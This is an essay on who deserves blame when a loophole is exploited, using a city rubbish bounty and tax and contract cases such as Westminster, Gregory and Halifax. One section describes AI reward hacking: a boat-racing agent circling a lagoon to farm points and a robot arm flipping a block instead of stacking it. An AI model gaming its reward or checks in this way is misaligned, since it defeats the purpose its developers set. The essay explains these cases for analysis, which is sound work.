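# Who Deserves Blame for an Exploited Loophole: The Rule-Maker or the Exploiter

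## What a loophole is and what it means to blame someone for it

A loophole is a way to follow the words of a rule while defeating its purpose. Lawyers distinguish the letter of the law from its spirit, and the same distinction applies to contracts, competitions, household chores and computer programs. The letter is what the words or code literally require or allow, and the spirit, or purpose, is what the rule-maker meant to achieve. Most of the time, following the letter also serves the spirit, so nobody has a reason to distinguish them. When someone follows the letter but defeats the spirit for gain, people usually argue about whether to blame the person who exploited the loophole or the person who left it open.

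People start using loopholes in childhood. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) introduces the behaviour with a case in which a mother tells her daughter that she doesn't want to see anything on the floor when she comes back. The girl piles her toys on the bed. She doesn't want to put them away and doesn't dare refuse, so she uses a reading of the instruction that lets her avoid both. The three psychologists surveyed 260 parents, and 93% correctly identified the loophole in a test story, though they had just read a definition, which will have helped. In a second study, 55 adults predicted how much trouble a child would get into on a scale from 0 to 3, and they rated the loophole about two thirds of a point below open disobedience. They were predicting punishment, not judging fault, but their ratings do suggest that people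 see using a loophole as different from ordinary rule-breaking.

### The rubbish bounty

Suppose a city wants clean parks and pays 2 euros for each kilogram of rubbish that people bring to its depot. A haulier brings 40,000 kg from private bins and collects 80,000 euros. He has met the terms of the offer, which sets no condition on where the rubbish comes from, but the parks are no cleaner because none of the rubbish came from them.

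The city is the rule-maker here, and the haulier is the exploiter, the one who gains by satisfying the rule's wording while defeating its purpose. The residents are a third party and easy to forget. They fund the bounty through their taxes and still walk past the same litter. They did not ask for this result, so telling the city that it got what it asked for does not answer them.

### Breaches, malfunctions and gaps left on purpose

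If the haulier had hidden paving stones under the rubbish, he would have broken the letter of the offer as well as its purpose, which is fraud. Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, describe legal circumvention as involving open schemes, with no misrepresentation and no violation of the law. Openness is a fair rough test. The haulier has found a loophole if he could explain to the depot clerk exactly what he was doing and still be within the terms, but he has committed a breach if the scheme depends on the clerk not looking under the top layer.

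A malfunction is different again. Imagine that the depot's scale shows ten times the true weight, so that a man who brings 4,000 kg collects 80,000 euros. The offer as written entitles him to 8,000, and no reading of it covers the other 72,000, which come from the faulty scale. This distinction is harder to draw with software. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, discuss a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground because of a bug in the simulator. They argue that the underlying problem was the designer's mistaken assumption about the simulator's physics. Where code is the only statement of the rule, a bug in it may have to count as part of the letter of the rule.

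Rule-makers leave some gaps deliberately. When a government lets people deduct pension contributions from their taxable income, it intends to give up that revenue. A saver who claims the deduction follows both the letter and the purpose of the rule, so the deduction is not a loophole, though it may look like one on a tax return.

A deliberate gap in a rule can still become a loophole if someone misuses it. Bankruptcy law often protects a family home, a pension and insurance from creditors so that insolvent people keep what they need to live. *Legal Loopholes and Voting Paradoxes* (Danaher, 2018) discusses a doctor who sees bankruptcy coming and spends his remaining wealth on these protected assets. The exemption covers him as fully as it covers a family that has lived in its house for twenty years. The creditors, the third party in this case, lose whatever he moved into those assets.

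Danaher worries that his own working definition of a loophole, which refers to using a vague or conflicting rule in a "seemingly perverse" way, comes close to assuming misconduct. His example is the football manager Alex Ferguson, who drove along the hard shoulder of a jammed motorway and escaped conviction because his lawyer persuaded the court that an upset stomach was a medical emergency. The newspapers called the lawyer "Mr Loophole", but Ferguson could reply that he was ill and used an exception for ill people. It is therefore safer to use "loophole" only to describe satisfying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, and to argue separately about whether doing so was wrong. People can still dispute the description, since they disagree about what a rule was for. The bounty example avoids that difficulty only because the story stipulates what the city wanted.

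On this view, loopholes arise mainly from the gap between a rule's text and its purpose. The legal theorist Leo Katz rejects this view in *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010), arguing that most loopholes have a different origin.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

People asked who is responsible for the lost 80,000 euros may answer four different questions without noticing. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart classified the senses of "responsible", and most later writers adapt his list. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, summarizes the list as "your job, your doing, your liability, your fault."

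*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adopts a test of causation that lawyers know as NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a group of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome, and the rest of the group would not have been enough without it. For the bounty, one such group contains the unrestricted offer, the haulier's deliveries of 40,000 kg and the depot's payment. Without either the offer or the deliveries, the haulier would have received no money. The city and the haulier therefore both caused the loss, but showing this does not yet establish that either was at fault. The paper cites NHS England guidance that advises people investigating patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether, because readers take it to imply blame.

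Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished, and either liability or fault can exist without the other. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, gives examples from criminal law. A firm that causes polluting matter to enter protected water commits an offence even if it did not know and could not reasonably have known, which Duff thinks is unjust. A guest who carelessly breaks a valuable vase is to blame, but he is not guilty of criminal damage because that crime requires intention or recklessness. Similarly, a court could order the haulier to return the money without finding that he had behaved badly. Or it could hold the city to its offer and let him keep the 80,000 euros, though his reputation would suffer.

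Porter and colleagues list causation among the necessary conditions of liability. That seems right as a statement of what the law ought to require, but actual law does not always require it. Duff mentions the offence of being found drunk in a highway, which a man commits even if police officers carried him there.

Unlike the other three senses, the duty to repair the rule concerns what someone should do next. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this prospective responsibility, as opposed to retrospective responsibility, and ties it to the roles people hold. Porter and colleagues add some sensible limits, including that the person must be able to carry out the duty and that it must not clash with their other duties. Only the city can rewrite its bounty, so the duty falls on the city once it learns what the haulier has done, even if nobody could fault the original wording. Neglecting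 the duty may then create new blame. If the council leaves the offer unchanged and a second haulier exploits it in the spring, the council can no longer defend itself by saying it could not have expected this.

### When someone is to blame

To blame someone is to hold them at fault for a wrong. Philosophers disagree about what blame fundamentally involves, but there is a fairly standard list of requirements for deserving it: the person did something wrong, had control over it, knew or should have known what they were doing, and has no excuse. Tognazzini traces the control and knowledge requirements back to Aristotle.

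Duff's example of a guest who knocks over a vase in his host's hall shows how a lack of control or knowledge can excuse someone. If a child ran into the guest and made him stumble, he lacked control. If someone had just put the vase behind the door he opened, he lacked knowledge that nobody could have expected him to have. In either case, he caused the breakage but is not to blame for it. Ignorance excuses people only when they are not to blame for being ignorant. Miller (2019), in *Ignorance and Blame*, compares two people who unknowingly put arsenic in a visitor's tea. One had an enemy who secretly swapped the sugar for arsenic, while the other keeps sugar and arsenic in unlabelled jars on the same shelf. Only the second is to blame. Much of the blame people place on careless rule-makers is for this kind of ignorance, because the drafter did not see the gap but should have looked for it.

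Philosophers have long disputed what control amounts to. Some require that the person could have done otherwise, while others ask whether the person can recognise reasons and act on them. The dispute seldom matters in loophole cases with human exploiters. The haulier is a competent adult who planned his route, so he had control on any of these accounts.

Duff also splits blaming into two stages, which helps when two parties accuse each other. If I drive into your parked car, you may demand an explanation at once, but you should not condemn me until you have heard it. I might have a justification, such as that I rightly swerved to avoid a small boy, or an excuse, such as that the steering failed although I had looked after the car properly. I am open to blame if my answer is a bad one, such as that I swerved to avoid a snail or that the steering failed in a car I never had checked.

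Both parties to the bounty have something to answer for, but their best defences differ in kind. The haulier will say that he did no wrong, because he brought what the city offered to buy. He obviously had control and probably had knowledge too, so his blame depends almost entirely on whether it was wrong to take the offer literally. The city can hardly claim that wasting public money is fine, so it will say that it could not have seen this coming. The dispute then moves to foreseeability (whether a reasonable person in the city's position would have expected the exploit) and to the precautions that such a person would have taken. People who mix up the two defences tend to argue in circles, with one side insisting that the haulier knew perfectly well and the other that the rules allowed it, when both may be correct.

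### Reward specifications and the boat that circled

Developers of AI systems write similar rules. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts over many attempts to increase that number. Developers set the program's measure of success, called the reward specification. Their actual goal is often hard to put into a formula, so they choose something countable that normally goes along with it, as the city did with kilograms.

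Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming, also commonly called reward hacking, as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, designers wanted a robot arm to place a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over, so that its bottom face was on top, without stacking the blocks. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such results to the specification rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

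The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that the company's researchers trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game gave points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for getting around the course, but the researchers assumed that a high score would reflect success in the race. The agent steered into an isolated lagoon and circled there, repeatedly knocking over three targets and timing its passes to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way, it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

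Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward, meaning extra points that guide a learner toward the real goal. OpenAI's own account is that they were the game's ordinary score, which the researchers adopted as their measure. The difference matters for blame because it means the researchers put an inherited rule to a new use. The score had caused no such trouble with human players, who mostly want to race, and OpenAI remarks that the vast majority of them would try to complete the course. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) builds a definition around this sort of failure, in which pursuing a proxy takes a system outside some reference range of behaviour and makes it worse at the true objective. The bounty fits this pattern well. Weight is a decent measure of how much cleaner the parks have become when the collectors are people who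 spend a Saturday picking up litter, but the haulier was not one of them.

Nobody lost anything in the boat episode, which OpenAI called harmless and amusing, but it is still useful for separating causes from faults. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists "AI" as the main cause and "Unintentional" under intent. A reader can accept both entries and blame nobody. Porter and colleagues assume that AI systems cannot be morally or legally responsible, which would leave the people around the system as the only ones who could be blamed.

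### The order of the questions

Anyone judging the haulier and the city would do best to ask first whether it was fair for the haulier to rely on the literal wording of the offer. If it was, he did no wrong, and it hardly matters how clearly he saw what he was doing. If it was not, the next question is what he knew about the purpose of the bounty and about who would bear the cost. The city should be judged next, on how much care it took over the wording, given what it could have foreseen and how much money was at stake, and on whether any wording could have closed the gap without creating worse problems. A drafter is not at fault for failing to write a rule that nobody could have written. It makes sense to ask how the two parties' faults combine, and whether the city's carelessness makes the haulier's opportunism less blameworthy, only after each has been judged separately.

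## Deciding whether the exploiter was entitled to rely on the wording

Courts have heard defences like the haulier's, that he brought what the city had offered to buy, for well over a century. Most arise in tax cases, because tax statutes are long and detailed and people have an obvious reason to search them for gaps. Judges in those cases decide who pays, not who is at fault, but most of their reasons apply just as well to a rubbish bounty.

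### The case for the wording

In 1930 the Duke of Westminster changed how he paid about a hundred of his employees to reduce his surtax, an additional tax on large incomes. He could not deduct wages from his taxable income, but he could deduct annual payments he had bound himself by deed to make. He therefore signed a deed promising his gardener, Frank Allman, 38 shillings a week for up to seven years in recognition of past service, whether or not Allman went on working. The Duke's solicitors wrote to Allman that he could still claim full wages on top, but that they expected him to accept only enough to bring him up to his old pay. Allman carried on gardening and received the same money as before.

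In *Inland Revenue Comrs v Duke of Westminster* (1935), the tax authorities argued that the 38 shillings were wages in substance. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the argument by four votes to one. Lord Tomlin wrote that every man is entitled to arrange his affairs so as to pay less tax, however little his fellow taxpayers may appreciate his ingenuity. Lord Russell relied on an 1869 judgment under which a person within the letter of a tax law must pay however great the hardship, while a person outside it owes nothing even if the spirit of the law seems to cover him. That is fair, because a government that taxes people its wording covers by accident has little ground to complain when the wording misses someone.

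Lord Atkin dissented, but he accepted that the Duke had a legal right to attract as little tax as possible. He disagreed with the other judges about the solicitors' letter, which he read as a binding contract for Allman to take the 38 shillings as part of his wages.

These judgments rest on a view about what people owe to a rule-maker. Citizens have a duty to obey the law that Parliament passed, and Parliament passed a text. Its members may have voted for it with different aims, and most had probably never thought about gardeners. A tax official's opinion of what they would have wanted is not law, and neither are the hopes of the councillors who approved the bounty.

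Fixed words also give people fair notice, so they can work out in advance what a plan will cost them. Lord Tomlin feared that if officials could tax the "substance" of a transaction, the tax would depend on what an old legal phrase calls the "crooked cord of discretion". Two taxpayers with identical deeds might then pay different amounts because different officials had read their files.

When the penalty is criminal, courts go further and resolve doubt about a statute in favour of the accused, which American lawyers call the rule of lenity. In McBoyle v. United States (1931), the defendant had transported a stolen aeroplane across state lines, and prosecutors relied on an Act covering cars, motorcycles and any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction because the word "vehicle" did not make ordinary people think of an aeroplane,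 and the Court would not punish him on the guess that Congress would have used broader words if it had thought of aeroplanes. Lenity applies only where doubt remains after a court has read the statute carefully. Because it protects people from punishment, someone who only has to hand back a gain has a weaker claim to it.

The exploiter also has a stronger claim to rely on the wording when only the rule-maker can change it. The city can rewrite its offer by Monday, while the haulier can only accept or refuse it. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it for much the same reason. The argument has less force against legislatures, which may need months to amend a statute and often cannot recover what people gained in the meantime.

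American judges have been as firm as Lord Tomlin. In *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), Judge Learned Hand wrote that there is "not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes". Dissenting in the Second Circuit's *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. Newman* (1947), he called taxes enforced exactions and dismissed any demand for more in the name of morals as "mere cant". This goes further than Lord Tomlin, who left the Duke's fellow taxpayers free to think badly of him. Hand's point is persuasive when critics cannot say what the right amount would have been, but less so when everyone can see what a rule was for and someone has got around it.

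### Why Mrs Gregory lost

The tax scholar Hoffman Fuller writes in *The Intent to Avoid Tax* that Hand's remark about patriotic duty is probably the most quoted text in all writing on taxation, and that writers who quote it usually go on to admit that the taxpayer lost.

Evelyn Gregory owned a company, United Mortgage, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor. She wanted to sell the shares and keep the profit. If United Mortgage had sold them, it would have paid tax on the gain, and she would have paid surtax when it passed the money to her as a dividend. So on 18 September 1928 she set up a third company, Averill. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and on 24 September she dissolved Averill and received the shares herself. She sold them for $133,333.33 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88. Averill had done no other business, and she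 had never intended it to do any.

The tax code exempted shareholders from tax on shares they received in a corporate "reorganization", which it defined to include a transfer of assets to a company under the same control. Mrs Gregory's steps fitted the definition. Hand accepted that they might match the dictionary meaning of every term in it, and that her wish to avoid tax was irrelevant. He still ruled against her, because a sentence can mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". Congress had been writing about businesses that wanted to merge, divide or rearrange their holdings, and creating a company for six days to transfer shares she already controlled was not part of running a business.

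Hand found this purpose in committee reports, which explained the exemption as a way to avoid obstructing ordinary business transactions. He also had earlier cases in which judges treated a transfer of a company's assets for cash and short-term notes as a sale, although it literally fitted the statutory definition of a merger. The Supreme Court upheld his ruling. Justice Sutherland, writing for the Court, agreed that the taxpayer had followed the terms of the provision, but he called the scheme a "mere device" in the form of a reorganization and thought that approving it would "exalt artifice above reality".

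The American and British decisions of 1935 are easier to reconcile than they look. The Duke's deeds bound him to keep paying Allman 38 shillings a week even if Allman resigned the next morning, a risk that Lord Macmillan thought few other employers would care to take. Mrs Gregory ran no comparable risk during the six days that Averill existed. The Duke had actually made the kind of payment that the tax rules described, whereas she had completed the formal steps of a reorganization without reorganizing anything.

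Losing also harmed her reputation less than someone exploiting a loophole might fear. Hand ordered her to pay the missing tax but did not suggest that she was a wrongdoer.

### Vehicles in the park

Hand's remark about melody and notes anticipated a wider dispute about whether the words of any rule can settle a case without considering its purpose. H. L. A. Hart, the philosopher who classified the senses of "responsible", and the American legal theorist Lon Fuller debated this in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958, using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. Hart held that "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning that includes ordinary cars, so a judge can apply the rule to them without considering its purpose. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars lie in a surrounding area of doubt, which Hart called the penumbra, where the judge has to decide whether the rule covers them.

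Lon Fuller asked how Hart would apply a ban on vehicles in a park to a working Second World War truck that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet hardly anybody would think the rule was meant for it. Fuller concluded that readers consult a rule's purpose even in easy cases, but don't notice because the purpose and the words agree.

The truck is a good argument against pure literalism, but it does not help the city much, because it uses a rule's purpose to exempt people covered by the wording. In a loophole case, the city has to use purpose to extend the rule to someone the wording does not cover. Lon Fuller's example of a rule against sleeping in railway stations is closer to that. One man, sitting upright at three in the morning waiting for a delayed train, has nodded off. Another has settled down on a bench for the night with a blanket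 and pillow but is still awake. The man on the bench has defeated the rule's purpose without breaking its letter, while the passenger has broken its letter without defeating its purpose.

Fining the man with the pillow might surprise him, since he can say that he read the sign and stayed awake, whereas letting the passenger off surprises nobody. Fair notice is therefore a strong objection to stretching a rule but hardly an objection to relaxing one. A reader can agree with Lon Fuller about the truck and still doubt that the haulier owes the city anything. Much also depends on the consequence, since a guard needs less justification to tell the man with the pillow to leave than a magistrate needs to fine him.

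Later defenders of literal reading, such as the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, added the practical argument that judges who look for the best outcome in every case may make more mistakes overall than judges who apply the words and accept an occasional bad result. This is a reason for judges to be cautious about relying on a rule's purpose, but it is a weaker defense for an exploiter who knew what the purpose was.

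### Thin ice

People who search for gaps in a law usually know roughly where its limits are, and some judges think they cannot fairly demand more notice than that. The classic statement of this view comes from the House of Lords in *Regina v Knuller (Publishing, Printing and Promotions) Ltd* (1972). The defendants published a magazine carrying advertisements from men looking for male partners. Parliament had decriminalised private homosexual acts between men over 21 in 1967, so the publishers could say they were helping readers do something lawful. The Lords upheld their conviction for conspiring to corrupt public morals. Lord Morris remarked that people who skate on thin ice can hardly expect a sign at the precise spot where they will fall in, and Lord Reid distinguished between exempting conduct from criminal penalties and making it "lawful in the full sense".

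Lord Reid's distinction is useful well beyond the criminal law, since a rule-maker can decline to forbid something without approving of it. But the case is also a warning, because the publishers were on thin ice as a result of the judges' view of homosexuality, which many people did not share even then. Lord Reid thought the precedent establishing the offence might well be wrong, but he let it stand for the sake of certainty in the law.

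Kahan (1997), in *Ignorance of Law Is an Excuse*, offers a theory of why courts might want it to be risky to rely on a law's exact wording. The better people know the wording, he argues, the better they can find conduct that is immoral but legal. He points to manufacturers who alter a banned drug slightly so that it is no longer on the official list but has the same effects. If courts excused every reasonable mistake about the law, they would reward people for looking for such gaps. Refusing the excuse makes that search risky and gives people a reason to behave decently instead.

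Kahan's main example is Julio Marrero, a guard at a federal prison in Connecticut. Police arrested him in a Manhattan disco with an unlicensed handgun. New York exempted officers of "any state correctional facility or of any penal correctional institution", and Marrero took the second phrase to include federal prisons. His instructor on a criminal justice course had told him so, and gun dealers read it the same way. Three of the six judges who considered that reading agreed with him, but the courts refused to let him plead a reasonable mistake. Yeager (1998), in *Kahan on Mistakes*, recalls facts that make Marrero less sympathetic: he had broken his employer's gun policy, supplied guns unlawfully to other people and tried to draw a gun on the police. Even so, the even split among the judges seems to show the kind of doubt that lenity is supposed to resolve in favour of the accused.

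Kahan limits his argument to conduct that would be wrong even if no law existed. Nobody can deduce from ordinary morality which financial transactions to report, so a good person could make an honest mistake about that and deserves an excuse. Yeager finds the theory attractive but doubts that courts can sort crimes this way, and he notes that lawyers were calling the distinction "long since exploded" as early as 1822. Still, the theory yields a rough test for exploiters, which is whether their conduct would have looked wrong to a decent person who had never read the rule. A manufacturer who sells a dangerous drug under a new formula fails this test, while Mrs Gregory arguably passes because nobody has moral intuitions about corporate reorganizations. Where a rule creates a reward or duty with no basis in ordinary morality, the exploiter has little to go on except the text and whatever the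 rule-maker has made plain about its purpose.

### Three tests for when purpose binds

Tax authorities in Europe and North America now have general rules that let them override a taxpayer's literal compliance with the law. The rules differ considerably in what the authority must prove and in what happens to a taxpayer who loses.

**The US economic substance rule.** Congress wrote the approach of *Gregory* into the tax code in 2010, as section 7701(o). *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*, by the tax lawyers Preng, Webber and Vasquez (2026), explains how it works. A court must find that the economic substance doctrine is "relevant" to the transaction. If it is, the transaction stands only if it meaningfully changed the taxpayer's economic position, leaving federal income tax aside, and the taxpayer also had a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. In most civil tax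 disputes the taxpayer carries the burden of proof, so the government can win without proving much. A taxpayer who loses owes a penalty of 20%, or 40% if the tax return did not adequately disclose the transaction, and good faith is generally no defence.

Neither requirement concerns what Congress was trying to achieve. The purpose of the tax provision can matter only through the word "relevant", and Congress told courts to decide relevance as though it had never passed the section. American judges now disagree about what that means.

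The main dispute is over a scheme that the telecommunications group Liberty Global called Project Soy. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms district court economic substance doctrine* explains that the company exploited a mismatch between the starting dates of two provisions in the 2017 tax reform. Crowell's *Threshold Relevancy Determination Rejected* reports that the company used four steps to turn $2.4 billion of taxable gain into a deductible dividend, and conceded that three of them lacked economic substance. The Treasury tried to close the gap with retroactive regulations in 2019, but a federal judge struck them down because the Treasury had skipped the required public consultation.

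The remaining question, which Judge Murphy (2026) called "narrow" in the appeals court's majority opinion, was whether the doctrine was relevant to Project Soy at all. The majority held that it is relevant at least when a taxpayer tries to "mechanically utilize" the tax code for a benefit that Congress did not intend (quoted in Proskauer's *In Liberty Global the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion*). Judge Eid (2026) objected that this relies too heavily on courts and the government to provide the clarity that taxpayers need. She would have required courts to check first, as a separate step, how earlier judges had used the doctrine, and she cited Patel v. Commissioner, a 2025 Tax Court decision that also requires a relevance finding.

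Eid seems right about the principle, even if Liberty Global is an unsympathetic example of a taxpayer harmed by its breach. The company used a date mismatch to make $2.4 billion of gain disappear, and it should have expected someone to object. The worry is about taxpayers who do something more ordinary. Preng and colleagues describe a pending case, Harty v. Commissioner, in which the tax authority wants a 40% penalty in connection with the tax code's own default option for instalment sales. If the government needs to argue only that "Congress did not intend this", people using a default option will struggle to know when they are safe.

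**The UK double reasonableness test.** Parliament enacted Britain's general anti-abuse rule in 2013. *Changing limits of acceptable tax avoidance* (Stevens, 2013) described the Duke of Westminster principle as "no longer sacrosanct". Under the rule, the tax authority must show that it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement. It must also show that the arrangement was abusive, meaning that nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action.

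Because of the repeated word, a judge who personally finds a scheme unreasonable must still ask whether a sensible and informed person could take the other view. If so, the taxpayer wins. In deciding, she considers whether the result fits the principles and policy behind the tax provisions, whether the taxpayer used contrived or abnormal steps, and whether he meant to exploit a shortcoming in the provisions. She must also take account of the opinion of an independent advisory panel. The authority carries the burden of proof throughout, which suits a regime that has included a 60% penalty since 2016.

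**The EU test from Halifax.** Halifax, a British bank, could recover less than 5% of the value added tax on its new call centres because most banking services are exempt. It routed the building work through subsidiaries to recover the full amount. In 2006 the European Court of Justice held that an arrangement that formally complies with the rules is still abusive if it produces a tax advantage contrary to their purpose and objective factors show that its essential aim was to obtain that advantage. It is not abusive if it has some other genuine explanation.

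The court also separated repayment from punishment. A company covered by this test has to repay the tax it wrongly recovered, but the authorities may not fine it unless a clear and unambiguous rule allows it. This seems the fairest of the three approaches to notice, because the exploiter loses a gain that the rule-maker never meant to give, and anyone who treats him as a wrongdoer must point to something he could have read beforehand.

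The choice of test can change the result. The Duke of Westminster would probably lose under the American rule, since nobody denied that his deeds were a device to save surtax. He would have a better chance under the British one. The arrangement with Allman was contrived, but a sensible person might think the Duke made a real commitment by taking on up to seven years of liability to a hundred employees.

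### Players and partners

In an openly competitive game, looking for gaps in the rules can be part of playing. At a Caribbean football tournament in 1994, Barbados needed to beat Grenada by two goals to go through. Under the organisers' rules, a goal in extra time ended the match and counted double. Leading 2–1 with a few minutes left, Barbados deliberately scored an own goal to force extra time. Grenada then tried to score in either net, because losing 3–2 would also have sent them through, and Barbados had to defend both ends. Barbados scored in extra time and qualified. Grenada's coach felt cheated, but he directed his anger at whoever had come up with the rules.

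"Don't hate the player, hate the game" fits that match about as well as it fits any case. Both teams had chosen to enter the tournament, could read the rules, and tried to exploit the same gap within minutes of each other. Most of the harm fell on people who had agreed to play.

Even in sport, the slogan has limits. At the 2012 Olympics, badminton officials disqualified eight players who had tried to lose group matches to get easier opponents in the next round. The format rewarded losing, so the players had a fair complaint about the game. But the players' code required them to use their best efforts to win, and spectators had paid to watch them do so. Because the authorities had written part of the game's purpose into its rules, the players could no longer dismiss that purpose as merely what someone else wanted.

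Commercial bargaining is like a game in some respects. Parties at arm's length expect each other to look after their own interests, and English courts have refused to impose a general duty to negotiate in good faith. A buyer who spots a generous clause in the seller's draft need not always point it out. Once the parties have a contract, in many legal systems they are expected to perform it in good faith, so they may have less freedom to look for gaps.

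Partners and trustees have taken on a duty to look after someone else's interests, so they cannot excuse exploiting a gap in the rules by blaming the rules. In Meinhard v. Salmon, a New York case from 1928, two men shared the profits and losses of a hotel lease that Salmon managed. Near the end of the twenty-year term, the owner offered Salmon a larger lease that included the same site, and he took it without telling Meinhard. Their agreement did not cover this situation, but the court made Salmon share the new lease. Chief Judge Cardozo wrote that people in Salmon's position owe each other something stricter than "the morals of the market place."

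Employment falls somewhere in between. In 1972 British railway workers deliberately slowed the trains by following their employer's rule book to the letter. The Court of Appeal held that they had broken their contracts, since an employee may not use the employer's own instructions to wreck its business. The workers would have answered that they were in a pay dispute, which is a contest between opponents. That answer has some force, because people who cooperate at work can still bargain hard over the terms.

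Much of the argument about tax avoidance is about whether taxpayers are in a contest with the state or a shared undertaking. Hand saw the state as an opponent that takes what the wording of its laws allows. The official guidance on the British anti-abuse rule rejects the idea that taxation is a game in which people may use any ingenious scheme. On that view, taxpayers are more like members of a club who share its bills, and a member who finds a clever way to avoid paying leaves more for the others to pay.

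### The haulier's reading of the offer

The tax tests indicate whether the haulier was entitled to rely on the wording, though the American one fits rewards badly. Someone who spends Saturday collecting 20 kg of litter in the park for the 40 euros may have no purpose apart from the money, and would then fail the requirement of a separate purpose, as the haulier may. But the city wanted people to collect litter for the money, so the motive of gain is irrelevant and a judge has to look at what the city was paying for. Halifax handles this better. Under that test, the litter-picker is cleared because he did what the bounty was for, even though his essential aim was to collect it.

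Whether the haulier can rely on the wording then depends on how much the city told him. Suppose the poster gave only the price and the address of the depot. He could reasonably have thought the city was buying rubbish, as recycling firms buy scrap, and he could not have learned from any general moral rule that only litter from parks counted. As a stranger answering a public offer, he was not bound by the councillors' unspoken hopes. Under the British standard he would have a good case, since driving rubbish to a rubbish depot was not contrived and a sensible person could defend it.

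If the poster had "Help us clean our parks" across the top, the exploiter could no longer say that he had no notice of the purpose. A judge who reads as Hand did might decide that "rubbish" under that heading means litter from parks. Others would still answer that a slogan is not a condition, and that the city could have added a condition in five words. It is therefore doubtful that he should be punished, but his claim to the 80,000 euros is much weaker than it was without the heading. It is weaker still against the residents, who never entered a contest with him, so he can't answer their complaint by telling them to blame the rules.

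Suppose instead that he owns only 4,000 kg of rubbish and drives it out of the depot's back gate and in again at the front ten times. A clerk books in each load without objecting. He still reaches 40,000 kg and 80,000 euros, and still meets the wording if the offer does not require new rubbish. But this is essentially the Averill case with a vehicle. Nothing has changed except the bounty he has collected, and it is hard to imagine a sensible person defending it, whatever the wording on the poster.

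His position also changes if he is a contractor whom the council already pays to keep its streets and parks tidy, because he has then agreed to serve the purpose the bounty was meant to serve. If he finds that the offer lets him bring in 40,000 kg from private bins, he should call the council before he loads the lorry.

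## Judging what the exploiter knew, intended and harmed

The contractor should call the council because he knows what the bounty is for. A stranger who knew only the price and the address could load the same 40,000 kg without owing anyone an explanation. The clerk at the depot would see no difference between them, so anyone who wants to blame only one of them has to find out what each knew and intended.

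### Buell's case for looking at the evader

In *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, the American law professor Samuel Buell (2011) points out that when legislators describe what they will punish, they also show people how far they must change their conduct to escape the penalty. Sometimes that change is ordinary deterrence and what the legislators wanted, as when a factory replaces a banned solvent with a harmless one. But if the factory switches to an equally toxic solvent that isn't on the list, the law has failed. Buell discusses three common responses to this kind of evasion and finds serious faults in all of them.

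One response is to tolerate the loophole. That is sensible when few people act near the edge of the rule, but Buell thinks it is a mistake when much of the harmful activity happens there, or moves there once the rule exists. The city can ignore one haulier who brings in a lorryload from private bins, but not if most of the rubbish at the depot comes from private bins, because the scheme would then no longer be mainly cleaning up parks.

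Rule-makers can also keep adding narrow rules. The city excludes private bins, so hauliers turn to builders' skips, and when it excludes skips, they drive over from the next town. Each amendment takes time and money, and Buell points out that rule-makers may always lag behind exploiters.

Or they can adopt a broad standard, such as paying only for deliveries "in the spirit of the campaign". This would catch every haulier, but it would also let a clerk turn away a pensioner whose bag is half leaves, or anyone he dislikes. Buell objects that broad standards give officials too much discretion and expose people to undeserved penalties.

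He would rather courts identified evaders by their state of mind, as he says courts already do when applying some good-faith doctrines. Suppose the city refuses to pay anyone for rubbish that he knows it did not mean to buy. The pensioner is still paid because she honestly thinks leaves count as litter. The haulier is caught wherever he finds his next load, and the city doesn't have to keep a list, but someone has to work out what he knew.

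### Consciousness of wrongdoing

American fraud statutes do little more than prohibit fraud, because a precise list of frauds would show evaders which schemes were still legal. Judges therefore have little text to apply when someone invents a new way of misleading investors. In *Novel Criminal Fraud*, Buell (2006) found that judges often ask whether the person knew at the time that others would consider the conduct wrong, which they call "consciousness of wrongdoing".

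His main example draws on executive loans at Tyco and Enron. A company gives its chief executive a $5 million credit line, and the board lets her repay her loans with stock options instead of cash. The company's lawyers find no rule against this and no duty to report it as a share sale. Three years later, as the share price collapses, she borrows $5 million and repays it with options twenty times in six months, turning $100 million of options into cash. The directors and shareholders hear nothing about it, and the company goes bankrupt.

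Buell worries that a prosecutor who charged her on these facts alone might be looking for a scapegoat. He then adds to the story without changing her trades. She asks the board to double her credit limit because of "greater cash needs", without mentioning what she does with the money. When reporters ask how much stock she has sold, she gives only the published figures, which show trivial sales. Buell thinks these might be closer cases. Finally, she tells the bookkeepers not to discuss the transactions with anyone else in the company, and by then most people would say she knew it was wrong.

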